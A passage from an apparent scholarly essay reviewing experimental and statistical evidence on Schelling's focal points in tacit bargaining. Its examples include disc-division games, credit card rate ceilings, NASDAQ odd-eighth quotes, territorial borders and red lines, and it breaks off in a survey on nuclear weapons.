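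Choosing between two letters is a poor imitation of bargaining, so these results may not mean that Schelling's river would be useless whenever one army preferred a different line. In 2013, Isoni and colleagues tested a game that is more like dividing territory. The screen shows a grid with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs worth different amounts of money are placed on the grid. Each player marks the discs he or she wants, and if both mark the same disc, neither gets anything. In some games one disc is near each base, which suggests that each player should take the nearer one. In others all the discs are in the middle column, equally far from both bases.

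The table gives the share of the available money that an average pair would take home in games with two discs.

| Values of the two discs | Discs in the middle | One disc near each base |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| £6 and £5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| £8 and £3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| £10 and £1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

Distance from the bases does not affect a disc's value, but it helped players coordinate a great deal when the discs were worth the same. It still helped when they were worth £6 and £5 and, less strongly, £8 and £3. At £10 and £1 the improvement was not statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of one group of players claimed the nearer disc, compared with 78 per cent at £6 and £5. Players can therefore use a conspicuous line to settle a mild disagreement, but they rely on it much less when it would leave one of them with very little.

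With eight discs instead of two, there are 256 possible sets of claims instead of four, but the rule "take what is on your side" is no harder to think of, and the spatial arrangement still helped. Some players left discs near the middle unclaimed. Having many options is evidently not enough to defeat tacit bargaining if a simple rule picks among them.

Players may find it harder to match in the unequal games because they want different outcomes or because one of them ends up with less. Isoni and colleagues separated these explanations in 2020 with a game named after a couple choosing between two pizza restaurants. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does, but neither minds which restaurant they go to, so the outcome is unequal without any conflict of interest. The results showed that conflict of interest was the main obstacle. Players matched less often in this game than in one with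 equal payoffs, but more often than when they preferred different outcomes, even with payoffs as uneven as 17 and 4.

The evidence suggests that hiding exactly how much a rival stands to gain doesn't help players coordinate, even if it gives them less to resent. In a 2019 study, Isoni and colleagues hid some or all of the disc values from the players. People who knew only their own values claimed the nearer disc less often than people who could see that their interests conflicted, and it seems this was because the uncertainty gave them another concern.

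The people in these games also decide alone, whereas governments decide through committees. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng (2019) gave some of the same games to teams of two, and the teams chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small. Culture may also matter. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) found that players in India were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more to a prompt towards an equal one. Rivals from different countries could therefore both look for the obvious solution and choose different ones.

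### Making one option more obvious

If a conflict of interest distracts people from a focal point, making it more conspicuous might lead them to choose it again. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, tested this with pictures of pies. Two players each chose a slice and earned money only if they chose the same one. One slice was red and the rest were white. In the games with a conflict of interest, one white slice favoured the second player, and every other slice, including the red one, favoured the first. The experimenters made the red slice more conspicuous by adding white ones.

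Between 53 and 55 per cent of people chose red when there were two slices, depending on the payoffs, and between 72 and 77 per cent did when there were eleven. The expected rate of matching also rose, from 49 to 57 per cent at payoffs of £15 and £6, and from 58 to 85 per cent when interests didn't conflict. Extra options made matching easier, which is evidence against the idea that a continuum is difficult because it has so many alternatives. Whether one option differs visibly from the rest matters more than how many there are.

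The effect did not appear in a second experiment, in which each person saw pies of every size. They chose red about as often with two slices as with eleven, and more often overall than the people who had seen only one sort of pie. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that players learned to choose the red slice when it was very obvious and then kept choosing it when it was less so. If that is right, rivals who have kept to one very obvious limit may find it easier to recognise a subtler one later.

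Words are a more direct way to make an option conspicuous. Russell Cooper and three co-authors (1993) studied a game with two good outcomes, one worth 600 points to a player called Row and 200 to a player called Column, and the other worth the reverse. In the basic game, players reached Row's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 62 per cent when both knew that Row had chosen first, though Column could not see the choice, and to 96 per cent when Row could send a non-binding message. Schelling had found something similar with a puzzle in which one player blurts out a letter before the referee forbids further talk. Eight of the nine people who heard the letter chose it.

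A message like this could just as well contain a number. It can also be very one-sided, since Row took three quarters of the points and Column nearly always went along. But the 96 per cent may depend on only one player being able to speak. Two governments can both make announcements, and if they announced different limits, they would again have two focal points.

All of these experiments make an option stand out by position, colour or speech. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, come closer to asking whether a difference in kind makes an option stand out. Students at the University of California, San Diego, tried to choose the same name as a partner from a list of two American presidents and one Chinese city. When the presidents were the obscure James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, 64 per cent chose the city, Tianjin, but only 22 per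 cent did when the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington. Replacing Tianjin with the much better-known Shanghai raised the figure to just 38 per cent, and the players matched no more often than chance.

These students could see which name was the odd one out. A separate group was told to match by picking the name that was different, and between 80 and 92 per cent chose the city. A second experiment, using photographs, gave similar results. Of the players who saw one man and three women, none of them famous, 57 per cent chose the man. When the three women were film stars and the man was unknown, 25 per cent did.

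The players in these games had no conflict of interest and no numbers to choose from, so the games don't test the strong reading directly. But they are evidence against the idea that a difference in kind is enough to produce a focal point. Players used a difference in kind when nothing else caught their attention, but neglected it when two famous names stood out, even though fame gave them no way to choose between the two. This suggests that "no nuclear weapons" works partly because nuclear weapons are famous, and that a less familiar category might not work as well.

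### Bargaining in the open, and over time

Schelling expected the same cues to influence people who could talk, though with less force. In a 2014 experiment, Isoni and colleagues gave players of the disc game 90 seconds to see each other's claims and change their own. These players cared most about collecting all the available money between them, and then about making the shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs mattered only when there were several ways to reach the same nearly equal division, and then it influenced which player got the larger share.

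Labels mattered much less here than in the silent version of the game. Once rivals can answer each other's proposals, they seem to bargain mainly over amounts. A limit that depends on a striking boundary may matter less in negotiation, and a numerical limit that divides the burden fairly may work better. Schelling's remarks about governments with plenty of time and lawyers suggest the same.

In many rivalries, the two sides never exchange proposals but can watch each other and adjust. Luhan and colleagues modeled this as a game in which two players claim assets continuously for four minutes and earn money for as long as they hold one unopposed. In one version, the first asset is worth 8 to Player 1 and 20 to Player 2, and the second is worth 6 to Player 1 and 8 to Player 2. If Player 1 always holds the first asset and Player 2 always holds the second, both earn 8.

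They could do better by taking turns. Suppose the first player holds both assets for half the time, earning 14, and for the other half keeps only the second asset, earning 6, while the other player takes the one worth 20. Both would then average 10. But they would have to work out this scheme and agree on when to switch without talking, and there are endless ways to split four minutes equally. Luhan and colleagues found that when a fair and profitable arrangement was this complicated, players tended to settle for a simpler one that paid both less.

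The result supports one of Schelling's practical arguments, that tacit bargainers need simple terms, but it doesn't favour limits of kind as such. "Never more than ten" is as simple as "never" in that both sides could follow it by doing the same thing every day, whereas an agreement to take turns needs a timetable.

### Restraint with nothing to enforce it

In the disc game described so far, claiming more discs is risky, because both players get nothing if they claim even one disc in common. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports data from 100 people on a version without this risk. The experimenters recruited them at the same time as the participants in the 2013 experiment. If both players claimed the same disc, they lost only that disc and kept any others they had claimed alone. A player could therefore never do worse by claiming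 every disc.

Even so, many people held back. Depending on the game, between 35 and 63 per cent claimed all the discs, and most of the rest claimed close to an equal share. They also favoured the discs on their own side. The paper interprets this as a sign that these players were asking what would be best for the pair, since players concerned only with what was best for themselves would have claimed everything.

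With four or eight discs, players could claim a little more than a fair share without claiming everything. Between 12 and 32 per cent claimed neither all the discs nor an equal or nearly equal share, and about three quarters of these claims were for more than the larger share. So some people did respond to a finer scale by claiming a little more, but more people claimed all the discs.

The restraint was widespread but achieved little. An average pair would have collected 43 per cent of the money when the discs' positions suggested a division and 40 per cent when they didn't. If half of the players respect a boundary and the other half ignore it, the ones who respect it lose most of what they hoped to protect. Much of the boundary's effect in the original game appears to come from the threat of a costly clash, which this version removed.

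### How an established division wore away

The experiments above cover single decisions or a few minutes of play. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) started with groups that already had a settled way of dividing the gains and watched what happened to it. They chose a game with a nearly continuous range of claims because an established focal point may be hard to dislodge when the choices are discrete. For example, a population can't drift gradually from driving on the left to driving on the right.

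Sixteen groups of 12 students played a bargaining game in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. In each round the computer paired the students at random, and each player claimed some lottery tickets. A hundred tickets would have guaranteed a $10 prize, so a tenth of a ticket, the smallest step in a claim, was worth about a cent. The player in one role could claim up to 10 tickets and the player in the other up to 5, and everyone played each role about half the time. As in the Nash demand game, both players got what they claimed if the two claims could both be met, and nothing if the claims were much too large. If the claims were only slightly too large, the computer accepted or rejected them at random, with rejection more likely the further they were over the limit.

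The students began with ten practice rounds against programmed opponents that gradually converged on one of four divisions, each of which theorists had proposed as a natural solution to such a bargain. The students then played 40 rounds against each other. Their screens showed the last claims of the other members of their group and helped them find the claim that would have earned the most against those players.

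| Division in the practice rounds | Tickets for each role | Distance of median claims from it, start of real play | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.1 and 4.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Equal fractions of each role's maximum | 6.8 and 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Largest product of the two shares | 8.4 and 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Largest total | 9.9 and 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All four sets of groups started real play fairly close to what they had practised. By the end, those that had started at equal shares or at the largest total had moved well away. The other two divisions lasted better, but both were equilibria of the game, so Binmore and colleagues' experiment did not cleanly test whether the second division would have lasted if it had not been an equilibrium.

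The equal split broke down in a way that closely resembles "why not a little more?". When both players claim 4.1, the player in the stronger role can ask for 4.5 instead. Under the lottery's formula, the computer would still accept the two claims 96 per cent of the time, which gives the stronger player an average of 4.3. The other player can't gain this way, because asking for even a tenth of a ticket more brings the same risk for a much smaller gain. That player's best reply to 4.5 is to lower the claim to 4.0. The stronger player's best claim is then 4.9, to which the best reply is 3.9, and so on. If both players always choose their best reply, the process stops at 6.3 and 3.6, where the stronger player can no longer gain by asking for more, nor the weaker one by asking for less.

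Each of these steps was worth only a cent or two. Binmore and colleagues had thought all four focal points might be stable, because they doubted students would care about such small amounts. They also ran the equal-split version with five more groups whose screens didn't show how much each claim would earn, and the claims drifted about as far.

This is good evidence that a numerical convention, even one as prominent as an equal split, can wear away by small steps. But the players weren't haggling. The computer changed their partners after every round, so no player made a concession to a particular rival in the hope of peace or tested whether that rival would resist, and nobody could build a reputation for standing firm. The drift also went in both directions. In the groups that began at 9.9 and 2.1, the player with the larger share came to ask for less. A theory of insatiable demands would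 not predict that, but it makes sense if players were moving towards the nearest point at which neither could do better.

A small but steady incentive drew players away from the equal split, despite its prominence and the precedent for it. The typical claims had settled by the 41st of the 50 rounds, practice included, at numbers that no one would have called prominent beforehand. These numbers were stable because neither side could profit from a further step. This agrees with Fearon's model, in which a rival may halt at an obscure point because the other side would fight over anything more.

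Two features of the experiment limit what the precedent's defeat shows. Everyone played both roles, so a person could accept unequal shares in each round and still finish with an equal total. The precedent was also only ten rounds old, and the students had learned it from a computer program.

After the game, about 35 per cent of the students told the experimenters that people in such a situation ought to play fair, and the rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power they had. The experimenters also asked what division would be fair. The typical answer in each group followed what that group had ended up doing, whether or not it was near where they had started, so the groups didn't regret leaving an old limit. If rivals come to regard each new position as normal in the same way, they may not realize how far they have moved.

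### Dangers that have a threshold

In the games so far, a line matters only because of what the other player might do, but some dangers have a threshold that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied such a case in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Group members could exchange non-binding pledges, then chose how much of their own money to contribute towards avoiding a loss that would hit all of them. When they knew how much the group needed to contribute, they usually reached the target, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when they knew only that the threshold lay somewhere within a wide range, contributions collapsed.

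To see why, suppose that missing the threshold costs each player £15 and that contributing one more unit costs the contributor £1. If the threshold is 150 units and the group has 149, the last unit is worth £15 to whoever pays for it. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by one in a hundred. That is worth 15p to the contributor, who will keep the £1. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of only ten numbers, one more unit is worth £1.50, so contributing makes sense again. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided the danger when the range was narrower than this and almost never did when it was wider.

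These groups kept to a numerical limit, but that doesn't make the number a focal point. In the example above, a threshold of 147 would work just as well as 150, because the payoffs jump at the threshold wherever it is set. When a line merely stands out, the payoffs jump there only if people expect them to. The two cases also call for different remedies. If a danger has a real threshold, research that locates it more precisely can change what rivals are willing to do. If the danger grows by degrees, more research won't reveal a natural stopping place, and rivals will have to agree on one or find something else that makes a number conspicuous.

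The pledges also matter, because tacit bargainers couldn't have used them to decide who would pay what. A group that knows the threshold knows how much it needs in total, but its members could still fail to coordinate on how to split that amount.

### Stakes, histories and harm

The sums in these experiments are small. People in the disc game with separate agreements earned an average of £7.21, including £5 for turning up. Parravano and Poulsen's results suggest that tripling the payoffs wouldn't change much, but even tripled payoffs are far smaller than the stakes in a war. Higher stakes might make governments search harder for a shared limit, but they might also make the conflict of interest look more like £10 against £1 than £6 against £5.

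The experiments are also short, which makes it hard to test the argument from precedent. In the silent disc games, players learned nothing about each other's choices until the end, so no precedent could form. Binmore and colleagues let a history develop, but we can't learn from 50 rounds in one afternoon whether a limit that has lasted for decades becomes harder to break.

Players also cannot hurt each other much. In most of these games, the worst outcome is that both earn nothing from a round, and neither can retaliate in the next. But the previous section's case against salami tactics depends on what a victim does after the line is crossed, and the governments Schelling described kept to limits partly because they feared what the enemy would do next. Adding retaliation to a game like the one at Michigan could show whether an equal split lasts longer when players can punish someone for departing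 from it.

Players in the laboratory also don't have to agree on what to count. A computer displays the scale, counts the claims and checks whether they are compatible, so players never argue about whether someone has gone over the limit. This favors numerical limits, which would be harder to use if players had to settle these questions themselves.

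## Statistical studies of markets, borders and red lines

Banks, share dealers and governments have much more at stake than students in a laboratory, and their rivalries last for years. Many of them also can't negotiate openly, because competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, and a government that opens talks about a strip of land may seem to admit that its claim is negotiable. They still settle on limits, some numerical and some of kind, and researchers can count how often those limits hold, though nobody assigned them at random.

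### Credit cards at 18 per cent

Firms that want to keep prices high face a bargaining problem much like the one Schelling described. They all gain if nobody undercuts, but each could gain more by undercutting a little, and they must somehow settle on one price out of many. In the 1980s most American credit card issuers faced a state ceiling on the interest they could charge, which may also have given them a rate at which to stop undercutting one another.

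Knittel and Stango tested this idea in *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion* (2001), which was published in a journal in 2003. Well over half of the issuers in their sample charged exactly the ceiling. That alone is weak evidence of collusion, because a bank that wants to charge 20 per cent will charge 18 if that is the legal maximum, whatever its rivals do. They therefore built a statistical model to separate these banks from ones that would be expected to charge less if they were competing. A statistically significant share of issuers charged the ceiling even though they would have been expected to charge less under competition. This tacit collusion was common in the early 1980s and weaker by the end of the decade, when banks had begun to compete across state lines.

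Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2024), in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*, cite another of Knittel and Stango's results, that the average gap between card rates and banks' cost of funds was larger in states with fairly tight ceilings than in states with none. If ceilings only restrained banks, one would expect the reverse.

Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan added quarterly reports from roughly 200 banks between 1975 and 1982. In 54 per cent of the reports, a bank's lowest and highest card rates were both 18 per cent, the legal maximum for about four fifths of issuers. Smaller groups of banks charged 15 or 12 per cent. In a typical quarter only one bank in twenty changed its most common rate, although the cost of money was changing a great deal. When the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates by about four percentage points in 1980, the lowest card rates did not change. Across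 all the surprise cuts, banks reduced their lowest rates on personal loans by about 0.3 points for each point of the cut and on car loans by about 0.45, but they did not reduce their lowest card rates. The personal loans were subject to the same ceilings, so the ceilings alone can't explain the difference.

On the strong reading of Schelling's claim, a number like 18 should not have held without negotiation. It held for years, but the banks didn't have to find it themselves, because legislatures had written it into law, much as the mediator in Schelling's puzzle suggested a $5 reward. The number also had a history, since Bank of America set the charge at 1.5 per cent a month, or 18 per cent a year, when it planned its first card in Fresno in 1958.

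There are two other possible explanations for the banks' behaviour. Some may have faced little competition, since the early card networks often licensed a single dominant bank in each area. In Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan's model, a pure monopolist with no rival to coordinate with also leaves card rates unchanged after a surprise cut. Some banks may also have discussed rates with each other. California's attorney general sued Wells Fargo and First Interstate for fixing card rates, and the two banks settled for $55 million.

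According to *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, banks were less likely to collude at the ceiling when it was higher and more likely to do so where a few issuers dominated the market. The first result is probably because a high ceiling leaves more profit for a bank that undercuts. If so, the ceiling helped banks collude where they could have sustained a high price anyway and only needed to know which one to choose. In Fearon's terms, it would have solved their bargaining problem but not helped with enforcement.

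This may also explain why experimenters have failed to reproduce the effect. Engelmann and Normann (2009), in *Price ceilings as focal points?*, put people in charge of competing firms and found no sign that a price ceiling drew their prices together. Engelmann and Müller suspected that earlier experiments had made collusion too hard. In *Collusion through price ceilings?* (2011), they designed a market to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible, but collusion was still as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and prices were close to what theory predicts for firms that simply compete. They suggest that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies.

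This result is a strong reason not to treat a prominent number as sufficient. It is weaker evidence that the problem lies with numbers in particular, since players who can't sustain any high price have no use for a focal point among high prices. Bankers also had years to learn that their rivals wouldn't undercut them.

Other field studies found results similar to Knittel and Stango's. *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices* examined the repeal of legal limits on the markups that wholesalers and shops could add to fruit and vegetables. Five products that had never been subject to the limits served as a comparison group. Abolishing the limits lowered prices, as one would expect if wholesalers had been using the maximum as a target. A study of petrol prices in eight cities in eastern Canada between 1999 and 2007 found higher prices where provinces had introduced ceilings. The study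 could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms, according to Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*.

### The missing odd eighths

Share dealers on NASDAQ, an American stock market, kept to a stranger limit, one that no law had suggested. In the early 1990s, several competing dealers, called market makers, posted prices for each stock. Each dealer posted a price for buying and a higher one for selling, and the gap between them was the dealer spread. Customers mostly traded at the best prices any dealer offered, and the gap between those was the inside spread. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar for shares worth $10 or more.

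In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) looked at 100 actively traded stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. If every price is an even eighth, the inside spread is at least a quarter of a dollar. At that spread, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250, compared with $125 at a spread of an eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or the other usual influences on spreads, and they concluded that the dealers had an implicit agreement.

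In 1996, after an investigation of more than eighteen months, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reported that dealers were following a rule. They quoted a stock only in even eighths of a dollar if its dealer spread was three quarters or more, and in any eighth if the spread was smaller. More than 80 per cent of some 3,200 stocks fitted the rule. The exchange allowed one dealer to quote a spread of five eighths while others quoted three quarters, but this happened less than 0.8 per cent of the time, because it would have left unclear which half of the rule applied. Dealers who narrowed their spreads usually went straight from three quarters to a half.

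Competing firms kept to a threshold of three quarters of a dollar for thousands of stocks, even though it is not an especially round number. Odd and even are different kinds of number, as a defender of the strong reading might point out, and this probably helped. "Keep spreads wide" is a matter of degree that each dealer could interpret a little more loosely than the last, whereas everyone can see when a single quote breaks the rule "no odd eighths". But the dealers created this difference in kind from an ordinary scale, and they used a number to decide when the rule applied.

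The case is a less clean test of silent bargaining because the dealers could complain about a breach in words, which Schelling's enemies often can't. Nobody needed to negotiate the number, but traders told the SEC that senior colleagues had taught them the rule as the professional way to trade. Dealers who narrowed a spread sometimes got angry telephone calls, and occasionally others refused to trade with them. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that dealers could punish a breach only because each quote carried a dealer's name. They predicted that dealers would use odd prices more when they could quote anonymously, and their findings fitted the prediction.

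Several economists doubted that there was any agreement. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of finance scholars, was sceptical that NASDAQ dealers could sustain an agreement. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributed the pattern to the economic characteristics of the stocks and to the way brokers steered orders to favoured dealers. Benston's *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* objected that Christie and Schultz had inferred wider spreads without measuring them. Barclay's *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (1997) did study spreads and supported Christie and Schultz, though Barclay was also a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers.

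The best evidence against an innocent explanation comes from Instinet, a private trading system that ordinary investors couldn't use. The SEC found that dealers there used odd and even eighths about equally often for the same stocks they quoted only in even eighths on NASDAQ, so they evidently had no objection to odd eighths as such. In May 1994, about 85 per cent of their prices on Instinet were better than the publicly displayed ones. The private system also made the public limit easier to keep, because a dealer who badly wanted to trade at a better price could do so there without breaking the rule in front of customers.

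### How the convention broke

On 24 May 1994 about a hundred traders met in New York, where the head of their trade association urged them to narrow spreads before a regulator forced them to. Two days later, newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's study. The Los Angeles Times (1994) noted that the data came from 1991 and that the two professors had since found the same pattern in early 1994. That evening one dealer narrowed its spread in Microsoft. The next day other dealers narrowed theirs in Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and two more large stocks, and began moving their prices by an eighth at a time.

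Some dealers retaliated by cutting further. Within 25 minutes of the market's opening, three of them had reduced their Microsoft spreads to a quarter of a dollar, and one admitted he did it out of frustration. Another trader used an odd eighth in Cisco to get back at the firm that had started it. Within three minutes, three more dealers had narrowed their Cisco spreads and switched to eighths. This kind of punishment looks the same as the offence, so each reprisal gave other dealers another reason to think the rule was finished.

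*The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) later examined 67 stocks whose dealers began using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. In both groups, the switch often took no more than a day, and spreads changed sharply with it. In the Michigan experiment, by contrast, claims moved away from an equal split a fraction of a ticket at a time. A dealer can't break a rule against odd eighths by a small amount, so Schelling's worry about precedent fits the NASDAQ case better than his worry about haggling does.

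Across the whole market, the change was slower. The SEC found that the share of stocks following the rule fell from more than 80 per cent before October 1994 to about 68 per cent in July 1995. Most stocks still followed it despite a class action that investors had filed the day after the news reports and a Justice Department investigation that became public in October 1994. Because these pressures came together, we can't tell how much of the decline came from publicity. But publicity probably changed what dealers expected of one another, since each now had reason to think that the others were afraid to be seen following the convention.

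### Round prices for houses

House sales give a simpler test of whether bargainers favour some numbers over nearby ones. Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, examined a large set of American home sales and found sharp spikes in final prices at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. A seller asking $352,000 and a buyer offering $347,000 seem to find it easier to agree on $350,000 than on the midpoint of $349,500.

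Pope and colleagues found that neither sellers' asking prices nor convenience could easily explain the spikes in final prices at round numbers. *Do Rounding-Off Heuristics Matter?* (2023) used records of individual offers and found that asking prices tended to cluster around figures such as $349,999, while final prices, like buyers' offers, clustered at round numbers.

Round numbers can help bargainers coordinate, but they can also affect how buyers judge a seller. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* studied millions of online sales and found that goods listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 5 to 8 per cent lower than goods at nearby precise prices, but the offers arrived 6 to 11 days sooner. Its explanation is that impatient sellers use round prices to signal that they will take less. *The Numbers Game*, by Mateen, Qian and colleagues, finds that round asking prices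 for houses attract more aggressive counter-offers, and suggests that they mark the seller as inexperienced. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a round number as a limit, because the other side may see it as a natural place to stop if it is a final price, but as a reason to push if it is an opening position.

Buyers and sellers can exchange offers, so house prices don't test what happens without negotiation. The spikes at round prices do show that some points on a scale are better stopping places than others. They don't show that round numbers help bargainers who are far apart, because the market has already narrowed the range to a few candidate prices before roundness makes a difference.

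Petrol stations come closer to silent bargaining, because they post prices for rivals to see but are not allowed to discuss them. *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations* (Lewis, 2015) found that prices were higher and changed less often where more stations used odd final digits, particularly 5 and 9, after controlling for other differences between markets. If only a few endings are acceptable, a station that wants to undercut its rivals has to cut its price by more, and they are more likely to notice. It seems to matter that stations use the same small set of endings, rather than which endings they use, since others could have served the same purpose.

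### Borders old and new

Borders are the classic example of a limit that both sides can recognise. Some follow a river or a mountain range, while others follow a line that an earlier government drew between two provinces, with nothing on the ground to mark it. If borders hold because of differences in terrain, rivers and mountains should hold better than unmarked lines, but if shared expectations are enough, old provincial lines should hold well too.

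In *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011), the political scientists David Carter and Hein Goemans found that states were less likely to dispute a new twentieth-century international border, or to confront each other militarily over it, if it followed an earlier administrative boundary. When Czechoslovakia broke up, for example, the Czech Republic and Slovakia kept the boundary between the two halves of the old federation as their border and had no need to work out a better one. Both sides already had maps of it, and their officials already knew which villages they governed.

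An administrative line is more than a coordination device. A border that follows one might last even if nobody thought it prominent, because people have built roads, courts and tax offices around the line and moving it would be expensive.

*The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (2016), by Scott Abramson and David Carter, compares territorial claims in modern Europe with borders from before the French Revolution, most of which had since disappeared. States were more likely to claim land where an old border had run. This suggests that a former border can serve as a precedent and shape expectations long after it has stopped dividing anything, although old borders may have crossed land that was worth fighting over for other reasons.

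The number of precedents probably explains why precedent calms disputes in Carter and Goemans but encourages them in this study. Two states can both expect to settle on a single old boundary, but when a region has changed hands several times, each state may look to a different one. The laboratory players who could divide their money equally or in proportion to their aces had the same problem.

Physical features mark borders less clearly than they seem to. The Rio Grande shifted its course in the nineteenth century, and until the 1960s the United States and Mexico disputed the land it had moved across. Iran and Iraq disagreed over whether their border on the Shatt al-Arab ran along the bank or down the deepest channel. Argentina and Chile agreed in 1881 on a line through the highest peaks of the Andes that divide the waters, then discovered that in the south the highest peaks are not on the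 watershed. In each case the two governments had a limit in kind and still had to settle where it was. A surveyed line that didn't depend on a natural feature would have spared them that argument, though they might still have quarrelled over the border.

The border studies therefore support precedent more clearly than physical distinctness. They count against the strong reading only indirectly, because most borders come from negotiation or conquest, and the lack of a river does not make a provincial boundary a numerical limit. But they show that a line can work when the ground is the same on both sides, as Schelling said of the frontier between Iran and the Soviet Union.

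### Getting around a red line

A red line is a limit that a government sets by threatening, openly or implicitly, to respond if a rival crosses it. Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies how states seize territory, argues in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that rivals often don't need to cross it, because they look for gains that the threat doesn't quite cover. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western half of the city without attacking the garrisons there, which left the Western powers to fire first if they wanted to force their way through. They flew supplies in instead, and the Soviet Union then had to decide whether to shoot down unarmed aircraft.

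Altman identifies four flaws that make a red line vulnerable. It may be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from nearby positions. It may be imprecise, so the two sides can disagree about what counts as a violation. It may be unverifiable, so the defender can't tell whether a violation has happened. And it may be incomplete, leaving other ways to make the same gain.

The list does not include being a matter of degree. Schelling's argument holds here only in that numerical limits are often arbitrary. A well-chosen number, such as the cap of 37 aircraft, can be more precise than a class and easier to verify. But a numerical limit can also be incomplete. If a government caps soldiers, its rival can send armed police instead.

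Altman's research on land grabs suggests that a border does not protect all the territory behind it equally. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman found that since the First World War states had taken territory far more often by seizing it and presenting the result as done than by threatening a rival into handing it over. A state that seizes territory this way has to estimate how much it can take without starting a war. Altman later found that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare after 1945, while attempts to take small areas continued, often in places with few inhabitants or no garrison.

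All of these seizures cross a border, which is about as clear a line as states have. If crossing the line mattered more than the amount taken, a state would gain little by keeping its seizure small. Governments apparently expect the victim to care about the amount as well, much as Schelling expected a government to overlook a few drunken soldiers but not an army. The border may still deter larger seizures, as when a state that would have liked a province takes only an empty island.

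### Limits that left no record

Researchers can only count the limits that somebody noticed. A cap that two rivals privately considered but never converged on will not appear in a data set. If they converged for a month and then gave up, the episode may look like ordinary competition. Suppose that rivals try 200 limits in kind and 20 numerical ones, and that half of each hold. The two sorts are equally durable, but a historian who counts only the survivors will find 100 limits in kind and 10 numerical ones, and may conclude that limits in kind are ten times as durable.

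The bias can also run the other way, toward conventions that succeed. Christie and Schultz noticed the missing odd eighths because the convention had succeeded across dozens of stocks. Nobody would have written a paper about dealers who tried to avoid odd eighths and failed, since their prices would have looked like everyone else's.

States also choose where to draw their lines. A government may announce a red line because it already expects an attack, and then even a well-drawn line will seem to fail often. Or it may announce only lines it can easily defend, and then even a badly drawn one will seem to succeed. New borders have the same problem. Leaders who want a quick and peaceful separation may choose the old provincial boundary, so part of the calm along such borders could come from the leaders' good relations. Statistical controls help with differences researchers can measure, such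 as the two sides' military strength, but not with a private willingness to compromise.

This is why the price ceilings are stronger evidence than their subject might suggest. Legislatures set the ceilings, which varied between states, so Knittel and Stango could see where banks clustered at the ceiling and where they ignored it. The repeal of the markup limits is better still, because the same wholesalers sold the same goods before and after it. Legislators may have listened to the industry when they set the ceilings, so neither case is as good as an experiment. But in both, the researchers knew which number was supposed to stand out before they looked at what the firms did.

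## Surveys and war games on the nuclear threshold

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who wrote a book on the nuclear taboo, told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint on nuclear weapons is that people think of them as different, much as Schelling had argued. Survey researchers can test this almost directly by describing the same strike with different weapons, keeping the deaths and the chance of success constant, and seeing whether approval changes. If it does, the reason should be the class of weapon and not the amount of damage.

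Such a survey can show whether people see a line, but not whether they expect an enemy to see the same one, which a tacit limit also requires.

### The same strike with different weapons

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, came close to this ideal design. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might bomb a factory making weapons for one of them. A computer varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person rated 20 strikes from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval).

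| Change in the description of the strike | Average change in approval |
|---|---|
| Conventional to cyber | +0.06 |
| Conventional to cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Conventional to chemical | −0.73 |
| Conventional to biological | −0.76 |
| Conventional to nuclear | −0.91 |
| "Some" deaths to "a massive amount" | −0.57 |
| 65 to 95 per cent chance of success | +0.18 |

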